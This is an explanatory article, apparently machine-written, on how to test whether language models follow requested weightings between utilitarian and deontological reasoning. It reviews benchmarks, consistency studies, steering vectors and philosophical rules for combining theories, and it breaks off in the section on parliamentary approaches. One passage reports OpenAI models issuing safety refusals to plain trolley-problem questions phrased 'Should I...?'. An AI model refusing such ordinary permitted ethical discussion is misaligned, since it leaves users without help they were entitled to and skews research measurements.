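# Testing whether language models follow requested weights over ethical theories

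## What a request for 70% utilitarianism asks, and three ways to test the answer

Language models can argue from an ethical theory when a user names one, and a user can also ask for a blend of theories in stated proportions. Testing whether the answer follows those proportions is hard mainly because the tester must decide what the proportions should change in the answer.

A user has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday morning. On Friday night, a food bank writes that a driver is ill and that twenty households will miss their delivery unless a replacement turns up. The friend could manage alone, though slowly and with some annoyance. The user describes this to a chatbot, asks whether to break the promise, and requests advice that is 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. Each share is a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights sum to 1. A request that splits the weight between theories,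 as this one does, is called mixed, and a request that gives all of it to one theory is called pure.

The argument for models that accept such instructions came before most of the experiments. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argued that a model tuned hard towards one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it. They proposed "steerable pluralism" as one remedy, in which the user specifies a value, a school of thought or a population, and the model's answer faithfully reflects it. They also sketched a graded version, in which the user picks a weighted sum of objectives, and the model should score at least as well on that sum when steered to it as when steered to any other. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, name two uses for graded moral control, social simulation and personalised assistance. Few people are pure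 utilitarians or pure deontologists, so a simple switch between the theories would serve either use badly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that only 13 tested steerability, with no standard way of measuring it.

### The two theories

For a utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. In the Saturday case, a utilitarian compares twenty missed deliveries with one friend's tiring morning and some lost trust, and will probably tell the user to drive. A deontologist believes that morality requires some acts and forbids others, and that good results alone do not decide which act is right. Because the user gave their word and the friend is relying on it, a deontologist will tell the user to turn up unless the friend releases them.

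Both names cover families of theories, and theories in the same family can give different answers about Saturday. According to *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, an online textbook chapter, utilitarian theories share four elements: rightness depends on consequences, the consequences that matter are effects on well-being, each person counts equally, and well-being adds up across people. An act utilitarian assesses the single choice in front of the user. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would produce the most well-being if people followed it, and "keep your promises" is a strong candidate. Deontology is at least as broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) presents it as a kind of theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, opposed to consequentialism. A strict deontologist holds the user to the promise, while a more moderate one lets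 a minor promise give way to a serious need. Even a request for a single theory can therefore leave the right answer open until somebody specifies the version.

### Four things a weight could govern

The 70% could most obviously apply to the verdict, meaning the action that the answer recommends. Since the user either drives or does not, this requires a rule for combining the two theories' evaluations and their weights into one decision. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and they can give different verdicts for the same 70/30 split. A verdict on a scale, such as how wrong it would be to break the promise from 0 to 10, allows more gradation, as does a compromise such as driving the early round and reaching the friend by eleven.

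Verdicts are also weak evidence about theories, because rival theories often agree on them. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give the example of deceiving a friend. A Kantian refuses because deception treats a person merely as a means, and a utilitarian may also refuse because the lie would reduce overall welfare. When both refuse, the verdict should stay the same at every weight, so a tester who records only verdicts can't tell whether the model followed the requested one.

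A weight might instead apply to the theory label, the name of the theory an answer cites. Yuan and colleagues have the model give a verdict and then one sentence that opens by naming either deontology or utilitarianism. Each answer has only one label, so a 70% share can only appear across many answers, or in the probabilities the model assigns to the two names just before it writes one. Labels are easy to count, but they may not match the reasoning that follows, since an answer can open with "from a utilitarian perspective" and then discuss only the duty to keep one's word.

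The share of reasons drawn from each theory is probably closer to what the user has in mind. The advice would then focus mostly on the twenty households and partly on the promise. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) show one way to measure this share in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes, and had another model sort the stated reasons into sixteen types, eight consequentialist (the wider family that includes utilitarianism) and eight deontological. Their score subtracts the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a 70/30 split would give +0.4.

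The models in that experiment weren't asked for a mixture, but the results show that reasons and verdicts can shift in opposite directions. When models decided first and explained afterwards, the score averaged 0.23, which corresponds to about 62% consequentialist reasons. When they reasoned first, it fell to 0.05, or about 53%. Yet their choices looked more consequentialist when they reasoned first. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger, the average rose from 0.64 to 0.79. Some of this discrepancy may come from the sorting scheme, since the measured share of consequentialist reasons depends on which reasons are assigned to each theory. The scheme counts "egalitarianism" as deontological, even though models that appealed to it more often also tended to save the larger group.

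Finally, the weight could set how often the model gives each verdict over repeated answers. If asked the Saturday question in a hundred fresh conversations, the model would say to drive in seventy and to keep the promise in thirty. This suits a simulated population, but it is odd as advice, because a user who asks once gets a verdict chosen at random and might get the opposite one by asking again.

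Models have also been poor at this kind of mixing, even with no ethics involved. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with odds of 70 to 30, and it chose the likelier one in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30. Reversing the odds reversed its choice, so the model was using the instruction, but only to pick the likelier option. Training can narrow the gap. In *Sample What You Say*, by Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), a small model gave heads a 68% probability for a coin whose stated chance of heads was 0.5%. After training on the task, it gave heads 4%, which is still about eight times too high.

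These quantities can differ within a single set of answers. A model could recommend driving and call itself utilitarian every time, yet still draw 30% of its reasons from the duty to keep promises. Whether it has followed the 70/30 request depends on which quantity the tester measures.

### Fidelity, monotonicity and calibration

Fidelity is agreement between the answer to a pure request and what the requested theory implies. Sorensen and colleagues count a response as faithful to an outlook if it "is consistent with, or follows from" that outlook. This combines a weak standard with a strong one, since many answers are consistent with deontology without following from it. They also note that a hard moral case may have only one faithful answer once the framework is fixed. In such cases a tester can write an answer key, but must first choose a version of the theory, because rule utilitarians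 and moderate deontologists can reach different answers from other utilitarians and deontologists.

Monotonicity is the property that raising a theory's weight never moves the output away from that theory. Going from 60/40 to 70/30 may leave the Saturday advice unchanged or make it more utilitarian, but it must not make it more deontological. This test is appealing because a tester only needs to know which of two outputs is more utilitarian, not what a correct 70/30 answer would look like. Yuan and colleagues measure violations by ordering the outputs for each dilemma by increasing utilitarian weight and calculating the share of neighbouring pairs in which the utilitarian measure drops.

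Calibration requires the requested weight and the measured share to agree in size as well as direction, so a weight of 0.7 should produce a measured share of 70%. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two. Yuan and colleagues compute it over eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Calibration is the most demanding of the three tests and the least well justified. It makes sense for the frequency of verdicts, but for reasons it depends on how one counts them, since a long paragraph about the households and a passing clause about the promise may each count as one reason. It doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no verdict, which has no share to compare with 70%. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a deeper objection, which is that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values think those values are incommensurable and cannot be traded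 off. On that view, a weight of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any quantity that a model's answer could match.

### A diagonal, a step and a flat line

A response curve plots the measured output against the requested weight. The three idealised curves below assume that the output is the share of answers labelled utilitarian across a large set of dilemmas.

| Requested utilitarian weight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 1 |
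|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0% | 30% | 49% | 51% | 70% | 100% |
| Step at 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat line | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The diagonal is monotone and perfectly calibrated, but this does not establish fidelity. The verdicts labeled with a theory's name at either end could be ones that the theory would reject, so testing fidelity requires a separate check against the theories.

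The step is monotone as well, and correct at both ends, but off the diagonal nearly everywhere in between. Someone who asks for 70/30 gets the same result as someone who asks for 100/0. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found this shape in a task with no moral content, in which models were asked to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. At a requested 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Turning the model's randomness setting up to its maximum made almost no difference, and the seven other models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, produced steps too. A step is the correct curve, however, if the output is a yes-or-no verdict, the combination rule is to follow the theory with more weight, and the two theories disagree about the dilemma.

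With the flat line, half the answers are labeled utilitarian whatever weight the user requests, even when the request is for pure deontology. The line is calibrated only at a requested weight of 50%, where it crosses the diagonal. It still passes the monotonicity test, because the share of utilitarian answers never falls as the requested weight rises. A count of monotonicity violations therefore needs a second measure alongside it. The simplest is the difference in height between the curve's two ends, which is 100 percentage points for the step and zero for the flat line.

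Single-number summaries can hide these differences. Yuan and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when weights and outputs rise in the same order. A perfect step measured at eleven evenly spaced weights, with an output of 50% at the middle weight, scores about 0.90, so a high correlation is no evidence that outputs change gradually with the weights. The step and the flat line also have the same average error over the whole range of weights, 25 percentage points from the diagonal, although the step depends on which theory has more weight and the flat line stays the same whatever the request.

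### Asking in the prompt and editing activations

The user with the Saturday problem can set the weights only by writing them in the prompt. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also use a steering vector. While a model generates text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and a steering vector is a direction added to those numbers to change how the model answers. One common method, which Xu and Sun use among others, is to run the model on the same dilemmas under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply one theory, then take the average difference between the two sets of activations as the vector.

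How strongly to add the vector is a separate choice. The usual strength setting has no natural scale, so doubling it does not make an answer twice as utilitarian. Yuan and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance where such a setting starts to work or where it starts to do damage, so they designed a method that accepts weights between 0 and 1. In their experiments, changing the method alone turned a near-step response into one close to the diagonal. The three tests apply equally to prompts and edits.

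## Pure requests: do models reason as a single theory would?

A test of weighted requests should start with the pure requests, which put all the weight on one theory. These need no combination rule, so the tester can compare each answer directly with the theory. Mistakes on pure requests also carry over to every mixture of the two theories, where they can cancel out and make the model appear to follow the weights.

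Suppose a model draws 80% of its reasons from utilitarianism when asked for purely utilitarian reasoning, and 40% when asked for purely deontological reasoning. If this share changes linearly with the requested weight, a request for 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology will produce 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% utilitarian reasons. A tester who looked only at the 70/30 answers would report almost perfect calibration, even though the model fails to reason purely as a deontologist when asked to.

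### MoReBench-Theory: marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains the most detailed test of pure requests. Its main benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas and isn't tied to any theory. A separate set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. The theories are Benthamite act utilitarianism; Kantian deontology; Aristotelian virtue ethics, which bases morality on what a person of good character would do; Scanlonian contractualism, which bases it on principles that nobody could reasonably reject; and Gauthierian contractarianism, which bases it on rules that self-interested bargainers would accept.

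The prompt names the theory, defines it in a paragraph and asks for reasoning and a decision based on that theory. This gave the models much more information than a user who types "be 100% deontological" would. The definitions also settle some questions about which version of a theory is meant, though not always as the names suggest. In the "Benthamite" definition, well-being can mean happiness, satisfied preferences or met needs, whereas Bentham cared about pleasure and pain. The Kantian definition includes a duty to promote other people's happiness, so a Kantian answer to the Saturday case may give the hungry households some importance too.

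To grade the answers, the team recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, reasoning only within the assigned theory, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion carries between −3 and +3 points (the paper calls them weights), and zero is not an option. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. The score is then:

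score = 100 × (points on satisfied criteria) ÷ (points on all criteria), ignoring minus signs

This follows the paper's description. The equation printed there would reward an answer for meeting a negative criterion, which looks like a misprint.

An invented rubric for a Kantian answer about Saturday, much shorter than a real one, shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Points | Answer | Credit |
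|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the promise as a duty owed to the friend | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Asks whether everyone could act on the principle of breaking promises whenever more good would result | +3 | Missed | 0 |
| Suggests asking the friend for release from the promise | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Recognises some duty to help the households | +1 | Met | 1 |
| Settles the matter by counting who benefits | −3 | Avoided | 3 |

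The answer earns 9 of 12 points, for a score of 75. If it had also settled the matter by counting, it would have scored 50. A blank answer would score 25 because it avoids the one forbidden move. It would score lower on real rubrics, since negative criteria carry only about a tenth of all points in the main benchmark.

GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did the grading, answering yes or no for each criterion. The team checked it against 7,176 expert judgments of three models' answers to 100 dilemmas from the main benchmark. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The judge scored 77 against the experts' labels, and a human expert scored 75. So the judge matches an expert about as well as another expert does, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. The amount is unclear because the paper also reports a Cohen's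 kappa of 0.75 between its experts (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), while a macro-F1 of 75 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.5 when two graders say yes equally often.

That check also didn't cover the theory rubrics. Grading against them is probably harder, because the judge has to decide whether a paragraph applies Kant's test or only uses his vocabulary.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and graded both their final answers and their reasoning traces, the text a model generates before answering. The average scores were:

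| Theory | Final answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 68.8 | 56.7 |

The paper's main analysis uses the traces, where the models did significantly better on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. The paper calls this partiality. Trace scores for closed models may be unreliable, because companies often release only a summary of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33 for its utilitarian traces and 76 for its utilitarian answers, and much of that gap may come from what the summaries leave out. The final answers matter more to someone who wants advice, and on those the models scored only 4 points lower for virtue ethics than for Kantian deontology.

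Chiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the partiality: these theories are common in academic writing, and training on human preferences may apply them indirectly. They tested neither explanation. Each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own rubrics, so the ranking could also come from some theories having easier dilemmas or more lenient criteria. The statistical analysis corrected for differences between models, which doesn't rule out this explanation.

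The results are fairly encouraging for a 70/30 split between utilitarianism and deontology. Models score almost the same on pure requests for either theory. Their scores, in the high seventies, are better than they look, since careful 500-word arguments that experts wrote about dilemmas in the main benchmark scored only 53 to 55. A split between utilitarianism and contractarianism would start from less even scores.

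High scores on both pure requests still don't prove that the model reasons differently for each. A long answer that covers the promise, the households and the friend's feelings could score well on either rubric, and the benchmark scores each answer only against the requested theory. Xu and Sun, who reuse some MoReBench dilemmas and definitions, score each answer against both theories. Their rubric gives no credit for naming a theory, following rules in general or reaching the theory's verdict.

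### When the answer and the explanation disagree

A simpler check, which needs no rubric, is to compare a model's verdict with its own explanation. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pull or Not to Pull?* with 27 trolley problems, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, usually causing some other loss. They told 14 models that they were ethics experts guided by a given philosophy, then asked whether they would pull the lever, yes or no, and why. Nine philosophies and a default prompt that named none produced 3,780 answers, 378 per prompt type. The researchers then flagged by hand the answers whose explanation argued against the verdict.

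| Prompt | Pulled the lever | Explanation conflicted with verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Default | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |

The deontology prompt had the highest conflict rate of the ten, at roughly 53 answers compared with about 19 for utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the explanation states a rule, such as never harming innocents, but the verdict follows the consequences when the stakes are high. Testers would record such an answer as deontological if they counted theory labels or cited duties, but as utilitarian if they counted verdicts.

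Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The paper describes its utilitarian prompt as a single-sentence slogan and its deontological one as a list of rules, and a list gives a model more to contradict. A low conflict rate is also weak evidence that a model follows the theory, because a model can explain a verdict coherently and still get the theory wrong.

In the lever column, asking for deontology moved the average only 3 points from the default, while asking for utilitarianism moved it 16. By this measure, a request for deontology is hard to distinguish from no request, although opposite changes on individual dilemmas could cancel out in the average.

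Refusals can look like deontology too. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o seldom gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. The rate was low because the wording "Should I...?" had triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked instead whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models tested converged on the utilitarian answer. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from decisions not to pull the lever.

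### One stance in three wordings

A model that follows a theory should also give compatible answers when the user rephrases the question. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four scenarios and three stances: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They wrote three wordings for each combination and gave them to three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which produced 108 answers. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. For each combination, the researchers then checked every pair of a model's three answers for contradictions.

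The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure comes from one scenario with the deontological wordings, where 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. In that scenario, a woman dying with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. The rates over all four scenarios are much lower. The paper's tables add up to conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. (The printed averages for the last two are somewhat higher than their own rows imply.) Two of the four deontology scenarios produced no conflicts.

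Even the 7 out of 9 result is weak evidence about pure requests, because the prompts never name a theory and only hint at one through talk of duties, outcomes or character. Hints at the same theory can also favor opposite choices. In one deontological wording, the lie is a breach of the universal duty to tell the truth, and the question is whether lying is right. In another, telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and the question is whether telling the truth is right. Since the questions are about different acts, a model could answer them differently without contradicting itself.

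The paper's worked example for deontology is not a clear contradiction either. The right choice depends on motivations and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm and long-term effects in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but a more obvious problem is that neither answer is especially deontological.

The design would be more useful if the tester named and defined the theory, asked about the same act every time, varied only the phrasing, and counted how often the verdict flipped. The flip rate under a pure request would then give a noise level that any effect of changing the weights would have to exceed.

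### What a theory actually recommends

None of these three studies compares verdicts with an answer key for each theory. Such a key is hard to write, even for a single theory.

One difficulty is that a theory can have rival versions, as in the Saturday case. A strict Kantian will forbid the lie to the dying mother, but a follower of W. D. Ross may allow it, because Ross thought that people have several basic duties and that none of them always overrides the others.

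A yes-or-no question can also leave out the answer a theory would give. In one of the trolley problems, pulling the lever saves five people and kills the person who pulls it. Under the deontology prompt, models chose to pull it in 69% of answers. Many deontologists consider such a sacrifice admirable but not required, so a grader can't mark either answer as inconsistent with the theory.

Missing facts are mostly a problem for utilitarians. In one MoReBench dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back when the most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would lose data that might help treat patients who are short of oxygen. A utilitarian would need to know how likely the climber is to get worse and how many patients the data could help, but the dilemma gives neither. The omission is partly deliberate, because the prompt for expanding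 the dilemmas specified choices that are very difficult to decide.

Chiu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by grading the reasoning in an answer. The theory-neutral rubric for the expedition gives 3 points for a clear conclusion, whichever it is, and penalises the claim that one option is universally correct. In a test on 30 dilemmas from the main benchmark, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two groups scored 53 and 55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Such a rubric works well if the requested weight governs the reasons in an answer, but if the weight governs the verdict, the rubric can't detect a wrong one.

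### The ETHICS labels and their critics

The best-known attempt at an answer key is ETHICS, a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality. It contains more than 130,000 scenarios, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Some deontology items pair a request with an excuse, and the model judges whether the excuse is reasonable. The utilitarianism items are pairs of scenarios, and the model picks the more pleasant one.

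Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that these tasks don't measure adherence to the theories. The theories differ in structure, but ETHICS tests subject matter they share. A rule utilitarian also cares about rules, but chooses them by their consequences. A deontologist can recognise good character, but defines it through duty. A model that judges excuses well has therefore shown an ability that adherents of any of these theories would want it to have. Pleasantness is also too narrow a measure of utilitarianism, since only hedonists reduce well-being to pleasure and pain.

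The two critics, both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 random items from each of the three theory categories. They disagreed with the original label on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontological ones needed more context. They also found that 18% of the deontological items could be answered without ethics, just by knowing what is physically impossible.

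The 19% is the least persuasive of these numbers. Philosophers have no special authority on which of two afternoons is more pleasant, and with a sample of 100 the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The structural objection doesn't depend on the sample and is more serious for anyone testing pure requests, because even perfect labels would not show whether a model reasons as a utilitarian or as a deontologist.

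Later researchers have kept using ETHICS but often claim less about what it measures. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of social pressure on models, uses the labels as a working reference, explicitly not as moral truth, and leaves out the utilitarian items.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, went further and rebuilt part of the dataset. They selected 500 items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and had three people relabel each one and give their reasons. The three strongest models matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items, but reasons matched much less closely. On the deontology items, where annotators could select several moral principles, the overlap between a person's selection and a model's averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two people was only 0.27, so most of that disagreement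 isn't specific to models. This low overlap suggests that an answer key for reasons would be harder to agree on than one for verdicts.

Some studies still use dataset labels to grade theory prompts. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) gave 12 open models prompts that combined an ethical theory with a system of values, and measured which combination best predicted the labels in four datasets, one of them the deontology part of ETHICS. This is a reasonable way to find prompts that bring models closer to the annotators' judgments. It would fail as a test of fidelity because it grades every theory against the same labels, so a faithful utilitarian answer counts as an error whenever the annotators chose a different one.

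*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more general worry that a model may react to a theory's name in a prompt, such as "utilitarian", by producing phrases like "maximize welfare" without engaging with the case. That study looked for patterns inside the models, so its prompts could leave out the theories' names. A test of pure requests has to include them, so it needs dilemmas on which the right phrases alone won't produce the right verdict.

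### Choosing the dilemmas

Changing the weights can only change a verdict if the pure answers differ, and the trolley results suggest that the difference may be small. Averaged over the 27 problems, models pulled the lever in 82% of answers under utilitarianism and 63% under deontology. If a request for 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology produced exactly that weighted average, the rate would be about 76%, 6 points below pure utilitarianism. For one model answering each problem once, that is a difference of one or two answers. Mixing utilitarianism with virtue ethics, which gave 80%, would leave almost no difference to measure.

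Testers therefore need to select dilemmas on which the theories clearly disagree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) offers a usable filter for the deontological side. It takes two-option dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset and keeps only those where three annotators agreed that exactly one option breaks the relevant moral rule. A tester could then keep the cases where the rule-breaking option also does clearly more good, with the numbers stated in the text. It would also help to ask people who know the theories for verdicts under several versions of each, and to drop any dilemma on which versions of the same theory disagree.

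The tester next gives the model both pure requests on every remaining dilemma, several times and in several wordings. Sometimes the model will give the same verdict to both, even though the theories disagree. Mixed requests on that dilemma then can't show whether the model follows the weights. The tester should report the case as a failure of fidelity instead of quietly removing it.

The test also needs dilemmas on which the theories agree, where the verdict should stay the same under any mixture. Small edits to one story can produce both agreement and disagreement. In the original Saturday case, the utilitarian drives for the food bank and the deontologist keeps the promise to help a friend move. If the friend texts to release the user from the promise, both will drive. If the food bank finds another driver on Friday night, both will help the friend move. A model that has only learned to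 link "utilitarian" with food banks would pass on the first two versions and fail on the third, because it would still tell the user to make the delivery.

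## What a 70/30 answer should be: one dilemma under rival rules

The right answer to a 70/30 request depends on the combination rule, so a tester may not know what it is even if the model answers both pure requests perfectly. Adding a third option and some numbers to the Saturday case shows how much the rules' answers differ.

The user can break the promise and spend the morning driving for the food bank (B), keep the promise and not drive (K), or drive the early round and reach the friend by eleven (C). Suppose a utilitarian and a deontologist each score the options for choice-worthiness, meaning how strongly their theory favours each one.

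| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted average at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: break the promise | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| C: compromise | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| K: keep the promise | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

The scores are invented. C does well on both because most households get their food and the friend gets most of the promised help.

Philosophers developed these rules for people who don't know which moral theory is true. The percentages in that literature are credences, or how probable a person thinks each theory is. Someone who asks a chatbot for a 70/30 answer may mean credences, but they may instead want to simulate a character, or they may accept both theories' values and care more about one. Applying the rules to the last two kinds of request requires an extra assumption.

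### Averaging the scores

The last column of the table follows the rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend in *Moral Uncertainty*. Multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. They call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. If w is the utilitarian weight, the totals are:

- B: 10w
- C: 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w
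- K: 10(1 − w)

At w = 0.7, C narrowly beats B. K wins below w = 2/9 (about 0.22), B wins above w = 8/11 (about 0.73), and C wins in between. So 70/30 and 30/70 lead to the same verdict, which neither pure request would produce. A tester who expects every mixed answer to match one of the two pure ones would mark C as a mistake.

The main argument for averaging is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7, even though the digit is already fixed. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. It would be bizarre if she had to find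 out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

They defend compromises like C with another case. Susan is evenly split over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain it is wrong.

The betting argument works only if the weight is a probability. If 70% instead expresses how much a user cares about well-being compared with duty, a weighted average is still the obvious formula, but the analogy with π no longer supports it.

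### Putting two theories on one scale

Averaging also assumes that a point is worth the same in both columns. Suppose the deontologist doubles every score, giving B 0, C 16 and K 20. The deontologist's view of Saturday is the same, because the order hasn't changed and C is still four-fifths of the way from worst to best. Yet the switching points move up to about 0.36 and 0.84. At 80/20, B had beaten C by 8 to 7.2, but now C beats B by 8.8 to 8.

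Halving the original deontological scores lowers the upper switch to about 0.57, so 70/30 now gives B, by 7 to 6.1. The right verdict depends on the exchange rate between the theories, which the user never stated. In extreme cases, a theory with almost no weight can determine the verdict. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which deontology has 1% of the weight but its scores are in the thousands.

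Philosophers disagree about whether a correct exchange rate exists. MacAskill and colleagues believe that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that where they aren't, a principled method can still put the theories on one scale. One such method gives every theory's best option the same score and every theory's worst option the same score, which the 0-to-10 scores for Saturday already do. (Variance voting equalises the spread of the scores instead.)

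The problem with rescaling is that its results depend on which options are listed. Suppose the user could also feign illness and go back to bed, and the utilitarian scores this −1 and the deontologist −10. Both put it last. But stretching each column to run from 0 to 10 again raises B's deontological score from 0 to 5, because breaking a promise to feed people is no longer the deontologist's worst option. At 70/30, B then beats C by 8.5 to 7.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and suggest measuring the spread only across options that aren't worse than some other option according to every theory. That would exclude going back to bed and put C ahead again.

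### Rules that avoid comparing scores

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends a rule that doesn't need the exchange rate. Under this rule, a morally conscientious person does something that the most credible theory permits. The answer is B at 70/30 and at every other utilitarian weight above 0.5. Gustafsson and Torpman argue that the rule gives consistent choices over time. They say its main rivals either are open to moral versions of a money pump, in which a series of trades that each look acceptable leaves someone worse off, or need a non-arbitrary way of comparing theories.

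One objection is that the rule ignores stakes. At 51/49, it follows the more credible theory even if the choice is trivial under that theory and grave under the other. MacAskill and colleagues also object that the answer depends on how theories are counted. If the 70% for utilitarianism is split evenly among three versions that all favour B, each has about 23%, so deontology has the largest share at 30% and the answer switches to K.

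Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories are versions of the same one if the person is certain they will never give different prescriptions. But almost any two versions will give different prescriptions in some case. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse off. Under the rule, this person should follow utilitarianism, even when the act it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

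This problem is less serious for a request than for a person's own beliefs, because a user who types "70% utilitarian" has already grouped the versions of utilitarianism together. It returns when users list the versions separately. A simple repair is to choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. This rule adds up the weight behind each option, so it gives B on Saturday however finely the user divides utilitarianism, but it still ignores the stakes.

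Gustafsson (2022) has since criticised the rule himself in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. The rule's selling point was consistency over time, but he argues that it sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices would have.

A weighted lottery picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows it, so it doesn't compare scores either. On Saturday it picks B 70% of the time, K 30% of the time and C never, because neither theory ranks C first. This is hard to defend as advice because, before the draw, the lottery is worth 7 points to a utilitarian and 3 to a deontologist, while C is worth 7 to the utilitarian and 8 to the deontologist. At 60/40, both would prefer C. The lottery is still suitable for simulating a population.

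Weighted Borda scoring uses each theory's ranking but ignores the size of its scores. An option gets one point for each option it beats. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, include a version of it for theories that only rank options, as they think deontology typically does. (They also subtract a point for each option that ranks higher, which doesn't change the winner.) At 70/30, B gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, C gets 1, and K gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. C gets 1 point at every weight, so it never wins outright, and the verdict switches from K to B at 0.5, as it does when the user follows a favourite theory.

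Adding worse options can change the winner under Borda scoring. Suppose there are two more versions of the compromise, C, one with half an hour wasted in a café and one with an hour, and both theories rank them just below C. C earns extra points for beating them and now wins at 70/30 by 3 to 2.8. The usual defence of Borda scoring is that some theories provide only a ranking. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a voting method is the wrong tool when a theory does provide graded scores.

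### Delegates and bargains

Bostrom (2009), then working on the problem with Toby Ord, proposed imagining a parliament in which theories have delegates. He called it a metaphor and admitted that it left a good deal open. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) fills in some of the details. With a 70/30 weighting, utilitarianism would get 70 delegates and deontology 30. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Because the delegates think every vote changes the odds, the minority has something to bargain with, and an option with almost no support can't win by chance.

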